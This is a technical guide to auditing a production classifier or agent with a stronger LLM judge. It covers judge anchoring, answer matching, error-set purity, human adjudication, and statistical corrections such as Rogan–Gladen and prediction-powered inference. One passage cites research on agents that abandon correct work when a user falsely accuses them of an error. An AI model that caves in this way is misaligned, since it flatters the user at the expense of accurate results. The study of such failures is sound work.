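The safest method, where the task allows it, is to give the teacher the same input as the student and hide the student's answer. A script then compares the two answers. This suits ticket sorting because the list of queues is fixed, and the script only has to treat "Billing" and "billing team" as the same queue.

Hiding the student's answer from the teacher matters because a model that sees an earlier verdict tends to favour it, an effect known as anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured this on data from the messaging company Infobip, where a small model had sorted campaigns into three classes according to whether they followed the rules. They asked GPT-4.1 to reclassify 222 campaigns that the small model had got wrong. Without seeing the old label, GPT-4.1 chose a different label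 for 34% of the campaigns and the right one for 22%. When the prompt included the old label in a note about an earlier attempt, these figures fell to 18% and 11%.

If GPT-4.1 were the teacher in an audit, its detection rate would have dropped by almost half. The note also contained an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label. But telling GPT-4.1 only that it was looking at a revision had almost no effect.

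A wrong label can also make the teacher misjudge a case it would otherwise have judged correctly. Kapetanovic and colleagues took campaigns that the small model had classified correctly and put a false label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, but it switched to the false label on 17 of them. A warning to ignore earlier labels seemed to help on this task, but in a separate test with numerical scores, the same kind of warning did not reduce the overall effect. Leaving the label out is therefore more reliable than asking the teacher to ignore it.

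However, a teacher that answers independently can still make the same errors as the student. GPT-4.1 repeated the small model's mistake on 66% of the campaigns, even without seeing the old label.

Grading the student's answer directly is often the only practical choice when many answers are acceptable, as with a written reply to a customer. The teacher then has to see the student's answer, and it may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that when strong models graded answers without a reference, they made more than 80% of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers.

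The judge that Liu and colleagues studied erred in the opposite direction, rejecting 77% of the queries that people considered correct in the sample of mostly flagged cases. About two thirds of these false alarms came from one column in the preview of the query's results, which was included in the prompt. The column contained codes such as "E" and "z", but the judge treated only the grades A to D as valid and faulted the query for including the others, although the question did not exclude them.

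Removing the preview cut the false-alarm rate on this sample from 77% to 7%, but the detection rate also fell, from 86% to 40%.

A student's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to the teacher. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested several changes to the judges' prompt. Telling judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and making them answer the question first raised it by 13%, though the effect varied between judges. It is simpler to remove the explanation before the teacher sees the answer, unless the operator wants to audit the explanation too.

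A teacher can also compare the student's answer with an alternative, perhaps one from a larger model, and pick the better one. This helps when quality is a matter of degree, as with the tone of a reply. But the teacher's choice only shows which answer is better, and both could be good or both wrong.

A judge comparing two answers can also be swayed by their order or length, or favour its own writing. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the judge to ignore order, length and the names of the models. Such warnings can be unreliable, so the operator should also hide the names and flag the student's answer only if it loses whichever answer comes first. If the student's answer is compared with the teacher's own, a third model should judge.

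### Matching free-text answers

When the teacher and student answer in free text, they can give the same answer in different words, and exact matching wrongly counts many of these cases as disagreements. Feng and colleagues had people check 141 answers to general questions, of which 115 were correct. Exact matching against a list of reference answers rejected 48 of the correct ones. A looser rule, which accepted any answer that contained a reference answer, rejected only 19 but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers.

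Format can cause even more trouble than wording. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that strict scoring counted 101 failures for one model on questions about Indian financial rules, but only 8 remained after another model reviewed them. The reviewing model was small and may have misjudged some of them. Still, an operator who trained the student on all 101 would mostly have taught it to format its answers differently.

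A language model is much better at this kind of matching than at grading an answer from scratch. Chandak and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 in both roles on mathematics problems. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the model scored 0.72 when it judged answers on its own and 0.98 when it compared them with a correct reference. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 as a matcher, so an expensive teacher can be paired with a very cheap matcher. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small classifier, trained on a million examples, that does the same job.

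Those results depend on a correct reference. In an audit, the reference is the teacher's answer, and if that answer is wrong, a good matcher will reject correct answers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested this by giving models deliberately false solutions to use when marking exam answers. Some correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from the false solution. The models still ranked the answers fairly well, but an audit needs each individual verdict to be correct.

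An imperfect reference can be better than none. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that judges were right 80.3% of the time without a reference answer, 83.4% with references from one weaker model, and 85.0% with references from another.

The matching rule has to cover noncommittal answers. The grading prompt in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) accepts a hedged answer if its leading choice is correct, and has a separate verdict for answers that refuse to choose. The matcher may also be unable to decide. When Feng and colleagues let graders answer "cannot judge", 79% to 89% of the answers that received this verdict were correct, so a person should review these cases rather than count them all as student errors.

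Matching to one reference answer doesn't work when several answers are right. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer, which removed more than half of their data, and they advise against simple matching for summaries, translations and code. Instead, one can write down what a good output must contain. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses a written assertion for each case, and a model decides whether the output satisfies it. For replies to customers, one assertion could cover a type of ticket, such as "the reply gives the date by which the refund will arrive".

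### Auditing agents that work in steps

An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as taps on a phone screen. Comparing the student's actions with the teacher's rarely works, because several sequences of actions may reach the goal. Once the student and teacher take different actions, they are shown different screens, so their later steps are no longer comparable.

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a phone agent from Xiaomi, describes a way around this. The teacher judges each action from the position the student has reached. It receives the current screenshot, the history, the goal and the student's action, and returns a score with a reason. A single low score may mean little, so the system reacts only after several low scores in a row.

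Errors in such records also cause later errors. If the agent opens the wrong app at step 3, most of its later actions will look wrong too, although each might be sensible in that app. Xiaomi's annotators therefore mark only the first key error. An audit that counted every bad step would give too much weight to runs that went wrong early.

It is easier to judge whether a long run succeeded by checking each part separately. Xiaomi's team breaks a request such as "search for this item and add it to the cart" into an ordered list of smaller tasks, and a model checks whether the agent completed each one. On 320 records, the model's judgments matched human checks 94% of the time.

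For some tasks, the operator can replay the agent's actions and inspect the result. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that spoil correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. On 60 records, replaying the actions matched experts' reading of the outcome 95% of the time. A model that judged the agents' decisions matched the experts 85% of the time on one measure and 88% on another.

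### What to record

The operator needs to record more than the verdict, because later steps depend on details that are hard to reconstruct. For each case, the log should contain:

- the input as the student received it, with the student's raw output, its scores and its version
- the reason for auditing the case and its probability of selection, without which weighting is impossible
- the teacher's version, prompt, documents and tools, and the order of any options it saw
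- the teacher's raw answer and its reason, before any matching
- the matching rule and its result
- any human verdict, with the type of error and the corrected answer

For an agent, the log also needs the goal, the history and a screenshot or similar record for every step.

The teacher's reasons are easy to leave out but very useful. Liu and colleagues found the problem with the letter codes by reading the judge's written reasons for 148 false alarms. The verdicts alone would have shown that the judge flagged too much but not why. Raw answers matter too, because matching rules change. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* keeps the original labels and has people relabel the affected sample whenever a scoring rule changes.

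A log this detailed contains a lot of personal information. Xiaomi removes names, phone numbers, account details and order numbers before its annotators see any record.

### Audits in companies

Companies have published little about using a stronger model to audit live traffic, and the closest accounts each cover only part of the process. Xiaomi collects failures from its production logs, but people diagnose them, and the teacher scores runs on a separate cluster of test devices. The Infobip study re-examined 441 stored cases. Liu and colleagues describe a system in daily use, but it checks machine-written questions and queries that the company uses for testing and training, not customer requests.

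The account by Liu and colleagues is still the most useful on cost. They replaced the faulty judge with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model they run on their own machines. On the random sample, its kappa with human verdicts was 0.94, compared with 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.7. Each Qwen call cost about one three-hundredth as much as an Opus call. For important runs, they use three judges and send a case to a person when the judges disagree, which happened in about 10% of cases.

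### Deciding when an audit is due

An operator who audits on a fixed schedule may notice a sudden change too late. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents D3M, a method for detecting such changes without labels or a teacher. D3M compares the student with slightly different versions of itself. These versions should mostly agree on familiar inputs and disagree more on inputs where the student has become less accurate.

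The method has three stages:

1. **Training.** The developer gives the student a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The student's normal answer comes from the average.
2. **Calibration.** The developer takes a batch of familiar inputs that played no part in training and draws many alternative sets of answers from the final layer. For each set, they calculate the share of answers that differ from the student's normal ones, and they keep the largest share. Repeating this with many batches shows how large that number normally gets.
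3. **Monitoring.** The operator calculates the same number, φ, for a batch of new inputs. D3M raises an alarm if φ is at least as large as the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration values. With α at 10%, this means that φ falls in the top tenth of what is normal.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where models are known to get worse. With batches of 50 inputs, it detected the decline 69% of the time on heart disease records from other hospitals, 74% on a new set of photographs and 99% on tissue images from other hospitals. With batches of 10, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart disease results varied widely between runs. An older method, Detectron, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the original training data and has to retrain models during monitoring.

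A useful monitor must also avoid false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy barely changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in other age groups, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

Even so, with α at 10%, an operator who checks one batch a week should expect about five false alarms a year. D3M also needs a student with the special final layer, so it can't monitor models that the operator can only access through another company's service. An alarm doesn't show which outputs are wrong, so the sensible response is to use the teacher to audit a larger sample of recent outputs.

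Some changes don't affect the inputs. If the company moves refunds from billing to a new team, customers will keep writing the same messages and the student will keep sending them to billing. D3M would detect nothing unusual, even though every refund ticket would now be in the wrong queue. A small random audit at regular intervals would catch this, as long as someone has given the teacher the new routing guide.

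## Telling the student's errors from the teacher's

Suppose the company audits 10,000 of the ticket sorter's outputs, and 1,000 of them are wrong. The teacher has a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. It therefore flags 850 errors and 270 of the 9,000 tickets that the student sorted correctly.

| | Teacher flags | Teacher accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student wrong** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
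| **Student right** | 270 | 8,730 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 1,120 | 8,880 | 10,000 |

The company sees only the bottom row. Its error set has 1,120 tickets, and the audit doesn't identify the 150 errors among the accepted tickets. The error set's purity, the share of its tickets that are real errors, is 76%. Purity is this low even with a false-alarm rate of 3% because that rate applies to nine times as many tickets as the detection rate does.

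### Why a better student has a dirtier error set

If the same teacher checks a student that errs on only 2% of tickets, it flags 170 of the student's 200 errors and 294 of the 9,800 correct outputs. Of these 464 flags, 37% are real errors. The rest are the teacher's mistakes, which now make up most of the error set although the teacher hasn't changed.

If e is the student's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

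purity = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f)

As e falls, the teacher has fewer errors to find and slightly more correct outputs to reject by mistake.

| Student's error rate | Real errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Purity | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,700 | 240 | 88% | 300 |
| 10% | 850 | 270 | 76% | 150 |
| 5% | 425 | 285 | 60% | 75 |
| 2% | 170 | 294 | 37% | 30 |
| 1% | 85 | 297 | 22% | 15 |

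Purity drops below half when the student errs on fewer than about 3.4% of tickets. Below that rate, reducing false alarms raises purity far more than catching more errors does. For the student that errs on 2% of tickets, catching every error would raise purity from 37% to 40%, while halving the teacher's false-alarm rate would raise it to 54%.

In programming benchmarks, a faulty test can make correct code look like the student's error. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems in which automatic tests accept or reject a model's code, so the tests act as the teacher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected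 working code for lacking details that were not in the description, such as a particular function name.

The share of false alarms isn't exactly 59.4%, because some failed attempts at faulty problems really were wrong. But training a model on these failures would still have taught it many of the tests' quirks. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, but as models solved most of the sound problems, the faulty ones became a larger share of those left unsolved.

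The errors that language models flag are also often not errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four models together as the teacher and treated the human labels in four factual consistency datasets as the student. The models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Experts who examined those disagreements found the label wrong in only 28% to 62% of them.

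Purity rose with the models' confidence. When the models put more than 95% probability on a different label, the original label was wrong over two thirds of the time. An operator who can't check every flag could therefore use only those with the highest confidence for the repair. But a confident teacher can still be wrong, and a stricter threshold lowers the detection rate.

The purity of an error set, meaning the share of flagged cases that are real student errors, depends on more than the student's error rate. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets and had people check them. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with very few bad labels, only 15 of 100 flagged labels were wrong, but in a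 collection of newsgroup posts with about 1% bad labels, 82 of 93 were. Because purity varies so much between datasets, operators have to measure it on their own error set.

### What happens when the student copies the teacher

We can return to the student that errs on 10% of tickets and assume, generously, that the teacher's own answer is right in all 850 cases where it flags a real error and that the repair succeeds on every audited ticket.

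If the student adopts every teacher answer, it fixes the 850 errors but replaces 270 correct answers with wrong ones. It also keeps the 150 errors that the teacher accepted, which leaves 420 errors in total. A new audit of the same tickets would reveal none of them, because the student and teacher would agree on every ticket.

The student now gives the same answer as the teacher on every one of these tickets, because it adopted the teacher's answer wherever the two disagreed and already matched it everywhere else. The 420 errors are therefore the teacher's own, and the student has the teacher's error rate of 4.2%. Further training on the teacher's answers can't lower that rate.

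If people adjudicate the 1,120 flags first, they throw out the 270 false alarms and the student keeps those correct answers. The student then has 150 errors, or 1.5%, fewer than its teacher makes. This is possible because the two systems fail on partly different tickets, and the adjudicators keep whichever answer is right.

| | Student wrong on 10% | Student wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the repair | 1,000 | 200 |
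| After adopting every teacher answer | 420 | 324 |
| After adopting only what people confirm | 150 | 30 |

Copying the teacher fixes 170 of the better student's 200 errors but creates 294 new ones, raising the total to 324. Copying increases the number of errors whenever purity is below half.

Adjudication has a larger advantage if the teacher's answer is sometimes wrong even when the student has made a real error. If that happened in 85 of the 850 real errors, a student that copied the teacher would end with 505 errors instead of 420, whereas adjudicators would supply the right answer in those cases. If adjudicators misjudged 5% of the flags, the total with adjudication would rise by 56 to 206, which is still less than half of 420.

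The 150 missed errors survive either way, because nobody has a reason to look at them.

### How to adjudicate

People anchor on earlier answers too. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people who labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they did make them more confident, and people accepted so many that the overall distribution of labels changed. When Schroeder and colleagues graded the models against the resulting labels, the models scored higher.

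An adjudicator who sees the teacher's verdict first would make the teacher look better in the same way. The tasks in that experiment were subjective, and the effect may be smaller where a routing guide settles most cases, but hiding the verdict takes almost no extra work. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes labelling text in several languages, annotators see a model's answer only after recording a first judgment. The engineers in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* followed the same order when they checked a later set of coding problems, SWE-Bench Pro. Five of them reviewed each suspicious problem, and disputed cases were reviewed again.

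The adjudicator also needs more choices than "student" and "teacher". Northcutt and colleagues asked five people to judge whether each image matched the given label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found that 2,916 of the 5,440 suspicious labels were faulty. But a majority accepted the suggested label as the sole replacement in only 1,428 of those cases. In 597 a majority saw both objects in the picture, in 293 a majority saw neither, and in 598 there was no majority. Replacing every suspicious label with the suggestion would have been clearly right about a quarter of the time.

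A student and teacher can disagree when both answers are acceptable. *TalkTag* (2026) presents a model that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech. Its output differed from the human reference on 44 test sentences. Reviewers who didn't know which version was which accepted both versions of 20 sentences and preferred the model's version of another 5. An audit that counted every disagreement as an error would have wrongly included those 20.

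Other cases have no right answer, or none that people can agree on. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) finds that when models classify Arabic comments as sexist or not, their errors cluster on comments that divided the human annotators. Nineteen comments made derogatory generalisations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". On 14 of them, one annotator had voted "sexist". Training a model on such "errors" mostly teaches it which label got two votes.

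Forcing raters to choose one answer hides cases where more than one is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares this approach with letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, and shows that a single answer carries less information when the instructions leave room for interpretation. For example, a ticket about a late refund and a crashing app has two reasonable answers unless the routing guide gives one problem priority.

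The adjudicator also has to see some cases on which student and teacher agreed, since both may be wrong. In 2007 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, published guidance that warns against a similar omission in medical testing, called "discrepant resolution". A laboratory compares a new test with an imperfect older one, uses a better test to settle only the disagreements, and assumes that all the agreements are correct.

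The guidance works through an example with 220 patients. The new and old tests agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong on 7 of those. A better test is then run on the 9 patients where they disagree. If the laboratory uses its results to correct the old ones, agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 sick patients when it actually detects 44 of 51. The corrections can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so even replacing the better test with a coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess tests without a perfect reference, also advises against this practice.

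This objection applies to the work of Nahum and colleagues. They kept the original label wherever their models agreed with it, then reported that language models score up to 15% better on the corrected labels. Some of that gain is surely real, since experts confirmed the corrections. But Nahum and colleagues did not look for labels that both the annotators and the models had got wrong, so the new scores are probably too high.

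An operator who checked only the flagged tickets would find 850 errors and report 91.5% accuracy instead of 90%. They would also conclude that the teacher had caught every error.

A procedure that avoids these problems could run as follows:

1. Write down the routing rules and the possible decisions before anyone reads a case. Choose adjudicators who know the rules. The untrained online workers whom Nahum and colleagues hired agreed with one another barely more often than chance.
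2. Mix the flagged tickets with a random sample of accepted ones, shuffle them, and remove both systems' answers. If the adjudicators know that every ticket is a disagreement, they will expect to find a mistake.
3. Have the adjudicator read the ticket and record every queue that would be acceptable, or record that the rules don't settle it.
4. Reveal the two answers in random order, without naming their sources, and ask for a decision. The options are that one answer is right, both are acceptable, both are wrong, or there is no right answer. Where the systems agreed, show the one answer. Keep the first judgment in the log even if the adjudicator changes their mind.
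5. Give difficult tickets, and a random share of the rest, to a second person who works independently. Let the two discuss their differences, and send what remains to someone senior. The two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues agreed on 76% of cases before discussion and 93% after it.
6. Use outside evidence where there is any, such as a record of which department solved the problem. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, which concerns errors in medical answers, *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) combines a medical expert's judgment with a separate check against published sources.

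The decision determines what happens to the ticket.

| Decision | Goes into the error set? | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right, student wrong | Yes, with the teacher's answer | |
| Both wrong | Yes, with the adjudicator's answer | Look for a gap in the teacher's instructions |
| Student right, teacher wrong | No | Keep the ticket as a test for regressions |
| Both acceptable | No | Change the rule that compares the answers |
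| No right answer | No | Ask whoever maintains the routing guide to decide |

Tickets without a right answer should stay in the accuracy figures even after being removed from the error set. The FDA warns that discarding unclear results is likely to bias the estimates. One option it gives is to calculate the figures twice, counting the unclear cases first one way and then the other.

A sample of 1,000 from the 8,880 accepted tickets would contain about 17 errors. Multiplying by 8.88 gives an estimate of 150 missed errors in the full set, give or take about 70. That puts the student's accuracy at 90% ± 0.7 points and the teacher's detection rate between roughly 79% and 91%. A much smaller sample provides little information. Even if people checked 300 accepted tickets and found no errors, the full set could still contain about 90.

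### Correcting the raw score

An operator who adjudicates every flag and a sample of the accepted tickets can count the errors directly. One who lacks the resources for this may estimate the student's accuracy from the teacher's verdicts alone. The obvious estimate is the share of outputs that the teacher accepts, here 88.8%. This estimate is wrong in a predictable way, so the operator can correct it.

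With the same symbols as before, the share of outputs that the teacher flags is

r = e·d + (1 − e)·f = f + e·(d − f)

Solving for the student's error rate gives

e = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the example, e = (0.112 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03) = 0.082 / 0.82 = 10%, so the accuracy is 90%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models as judges and write it in terms of accuracy. If p is the share that the judge accepts, q0 its specificity (the detection rate) and q1 its sensitivity (one minus the false-alarm rate), then

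accuracy = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1) = (0.888 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.90

With this teacher, the raw score is too high for students that are right less than 83% of the time and too low for better ones. The student that gets 2% of tickets wrong would get a raw score of 95.4%.

Estimating the teacher's two rates from a calibration set adds uncertainty. Let n be the number of audited outputs, m0 the number of calibration cases in which the student was wrong, and m1 the number in which it was right. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy a as

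variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)²·d(1 − d)/m0 + a²·f(1 − f)/m1] / (d − f)²

With 10,000 audited tickets and 200 calibration cases of each kind, the terms in the square brackets are:

| Source of uncertainty | Value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Which tickets entered the audit | 0.0000099 | 7% |
| Detection rate | 0.0000064 | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.0001179 | 88% |

They add up to 0.0001342. The square root is 0.0116, and dividing by 0.82 gives a standard error of 0.0141. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about ±2.8 points. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable when samples are small. Here, this adjustment moves the centre to 90.5% and widens the interval to about ±3.0 points.

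Nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms, because 90% of the tickets could produce one. In 200 correct outputs, the operator would see about six false alarms. If there were nine, the estimated accuracy would be 91.7% instead of 90%. Auditing more tickets would hardly reduce this uncertainty.

It's better to label more correct outputs than wrong ones. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration cases between the two. In this example, the rule would split 400 cases into about 312 correct outputs and 88 wrong ones, which narrows the simple interval from ±2.8 to ±2.4 points.

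To find the 200 wrong outputs by labelling random tickets, people would have to read about 2,000, and those labels alone would give the student's accuracy to within ±1.3 points. The correction therefore saves work mainly when labelled errors already exist, for example from customer complaints. Errors from an earlier audit with the same teacher can't be used, because they include only the ones the teacher caught.

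### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, measures the raw score's overall error directly instead of using the two rates. The operator has people label a random sample of outputs, subtracts the share the teacher accepts from the share people consider right, and adds the difference to the raw score.

In a random sample of 400 tickets, the teacher would raise about 10.8 false alarms and miss 6 errors on average, so the score it gives would be too low by 4.8 tickets, or 1.2 points. Adding 1.2 points to 88.8% gives 90%.

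A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight the teacher's verdicts deserve:

accuracy = human score on the sample + λ × (teacher's score on the audit − teacher's score on the sample)

This is ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ is 1 and uses only the human labels when λ is 0. The best value depends on how closely the teacher's verdicts follow the human ones. It is about 0.71 for the student that errs on 10% of tickets and 0.35 for the one that errs on 2%.

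Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, they also showed that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method of this kind can be. Their formulas give these 95% intervals for the ticket sorter, with 400 random tickets labelled by people and 10,000 others judged by the teacher:

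| Method | Student wrong on 10% | Student wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.9 points | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.5 points | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 points | ±1.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.9 points | ±1.2 points |

The right-hand column is only approximate, since 400 tickets would contain about eight errors. But it shows that when the student is good, adding the teacher's verdicts can give a worse estimate than using the human labels alone. With this teacher, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a worse estimate than human labels alone once the student's error rate falls below about 5.4%, however many tickets the teacher judges. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven models they tested was accurate enough for the correction to improve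 on human labels.

The advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that its calibration cases don't need the same mix of right and wrong outputs as the audit. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference does need the same mix. Suppose the operator uses the calibration set with 200 right and 200 wrong outputs. The teacher accepts 56% of them, while the true accuracy is 50%, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 6 points from the teacher's score in the audit and estimates the student's accuracy as 82.8%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 90%, because it measures the teacher's acceptance rate separately for right and wrong outputs.

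PPI++ is the better choice for a random calibration sample, and Rogan–Gladen is better for one that contains extra errors. Even then, Rogan–Gladen works only if the teacher is as likely to catch errors in the calibration set as in live traffic.

### When the corrections mislead

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when that condition fails. The key quantity is Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0.82 for the ticket teacher and 0 for a teacher that flags right and wrong outputs equally often. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so when J is low, a small error in either rate causes a large error in the result.

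Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen when Mistral Large judged the answers. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so one set of rates could not fit both models. PPI++ with separate calibration for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was far too high.

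The mathematics questions are more worrying because the warning signs were weaker. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference between the judge's J values was small enough to be chance. The correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler advises measuring the judge's rates on each model separately, reporting J and its difference between models with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. The ticket teacher has a higher J than any of the judges in these comparisons, none of which exceeded about 0.67. But an operator checking whether a repair worked is also comparing two models, the student before and after the repair.

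### Measuring the teacher again after a repair

Because a repair leaves behind the errors that the teacher misses, the teacher's detection rate falls even if nobody touches the teacher.

Suppose the repair fixes four fifths of the kinds of error the teacher detects, has no effect on the kinds it misses and causes no regressions. On a new batch of 10,000 tickets, the student makes 320 errors. The teacher flags 170 of them and misses 150, so its detection rate has fallen from 85% to 53%. It also raises 270 false alarms, as many as before, for a total of 440 flags.

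An operator who still uses the old rates would calculate an error rate of (0.044 − 0.03) / 0.82, or 1.7%, when the true rate is 3.2%. If the repair had fixed every kind of error that the teacher detects, the calculated rate would be slightly below zero, and the operator would round it up to zero although 150 errors remained. The teacher's new detection rate would be zero, and no correction could make its verdicts useful for finding the remaining errors.

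Prediction-powered inference happens to give the right accuracy after this repair, because the missed errors and false alarms stay the same and the old adjustment of 1.2 points still applies. If the student has copied the teacher, the false alarms disappear and the method fails, giving an accuracy of 101.2%. The operator can't tell in advance which kind of change a repair will cause.

Either method is safe only with new labels from the repaired student. Repeating the adjudication is often the simplest way to get them. If people check all 440 flags and 1,000 of the accepted tickets, they can estimate the new error rate to within about 0.7 points. Checking 1,440 random tickets instead would estimate it to within about 0.9 points and find only about 46 errors for the next repair, compared with about 186 from adjudication.

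## Correcting the student without retraining it

After adjudication, the company has 850 tickets that its sorter misrouted, each labeled with the correct queue. It could retrain the sorter on them, but retraining changes weights that the sorter also uses for the 9,000 tickets it gets right. A corrector leaves the weights unchanged and acts only when a new ticket resembles known errors.

*One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) proposed correcting a model with "miniature low-cost and low-risk additions" instead of retraining it. Operators can also stack these additions. Gorban and colleagues treat a student with a corrector as a new student, which can get its own corrector, so that new fixes don't undo earlier ones.

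### Building a corrector

Tyukin and colleagues start from the student's recorded states, the lists of numbers that describe each case, and proceed as follows:

1. Subtract the average state from every state, so that a typical case sits at zero.
2. If the states barely vary in some directions, drop those and keep the remaining m. The next step would otherwise magnify the noise in them.
3. Whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that the states vary equally in every direction and no two features are correlated.
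4. Group the errors into clusters that lie in roughly the same direction from the centre. An ordinary method such as k-means will do.
5. For each cluster, fit a Fisher linear discriminant, a weighted sum of the features that gives high scores to the cluster's errors and low scores to other cases.
6. Set the cluster's threshold to the lowest score among its errors, so that all of them reach it.
7. Score each new case. If it reaches the threshold of any cluster, the corrector fires and switches the label, blocks the output or reports an error.

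A formula gives the weights in step 5 directly, without the repeated passes over the data that training a network needs:

w = (C₁ + C₂)⁻¹ × (average of the cluster − average of all other cases)

C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the other cases and of the cluster. When there are few errors, the matrix term has almost no effect after whitening, and w points roughly from the centre of the data towards the cluster.

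Suppose one cluster holds 40 tickets about a payment plan whose name the sorter misclassifies as software, and the lowest score among them, which sets the threshold, is 2.4. Whitening gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1. If the correct tickets' scores also follow a bell curve around zero, the corrector wrongly fires on 0.8% of them, or about 74 of the 9,000. If a single false alarm with a score of 0.9 were left in the cluster, the threshold would drop to 0.9 and the corrector would wrongly fire on about 1,660.

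On a yes-or-no task, the corrector can flip the answer. When a ticket could go to any of many queues, the corrector firing means only that the sorter probably chose the wrong one. If nearly all the misrouted tickets in the cluster belong in billing, the corrector can send the ticket there. Otherwise, it should hold the ticket for a person or another model.

### Removing wrong firings

The two remedies for wrong firings are to use more and tighter clusters and to add a second stage, as Tyukin and colleagues do. For each cluster, their procedure collects the correct cases on which the first discriminant fires. It projects these cases and the cluster's errors onto the plane where the first score equals its threshold, then fits a second discriminant to separate the two groups there. The corrector fires only if a case passes both tests. If the errors and wrong firings for any cluster add up to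 more than m, the procedure increases the number of clusters and starts again.

The limit of m comes from geometry. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, note that in n dimensions a plane can separate any two groups totalling up to n + 1 points, unless the points line up in some special way. The procedure projects the cases onto a plane with m − 1 dimensions, so up to m cases are always separable. With 200 features, the second stage is bound to separate the 40 errors from the 74 wrong firings.

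Perfect separation of those 114 recorded tickets would be just as certain if their labels had been random, so it is no evidence that the second stage works on new tickets. The operator needs to test the second stage on fresh ones.

### Why one plane can isolate an error

A plane cuts three-dimensional space into two halves. In n dimensions, a plane is the set of points where a weighted sum of the coordinates equals a fixed value, which is what a discriminant and its threshold define. Gorban and Tyukin use points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 to explain why such a plane can separate one random point from a huge number of others.

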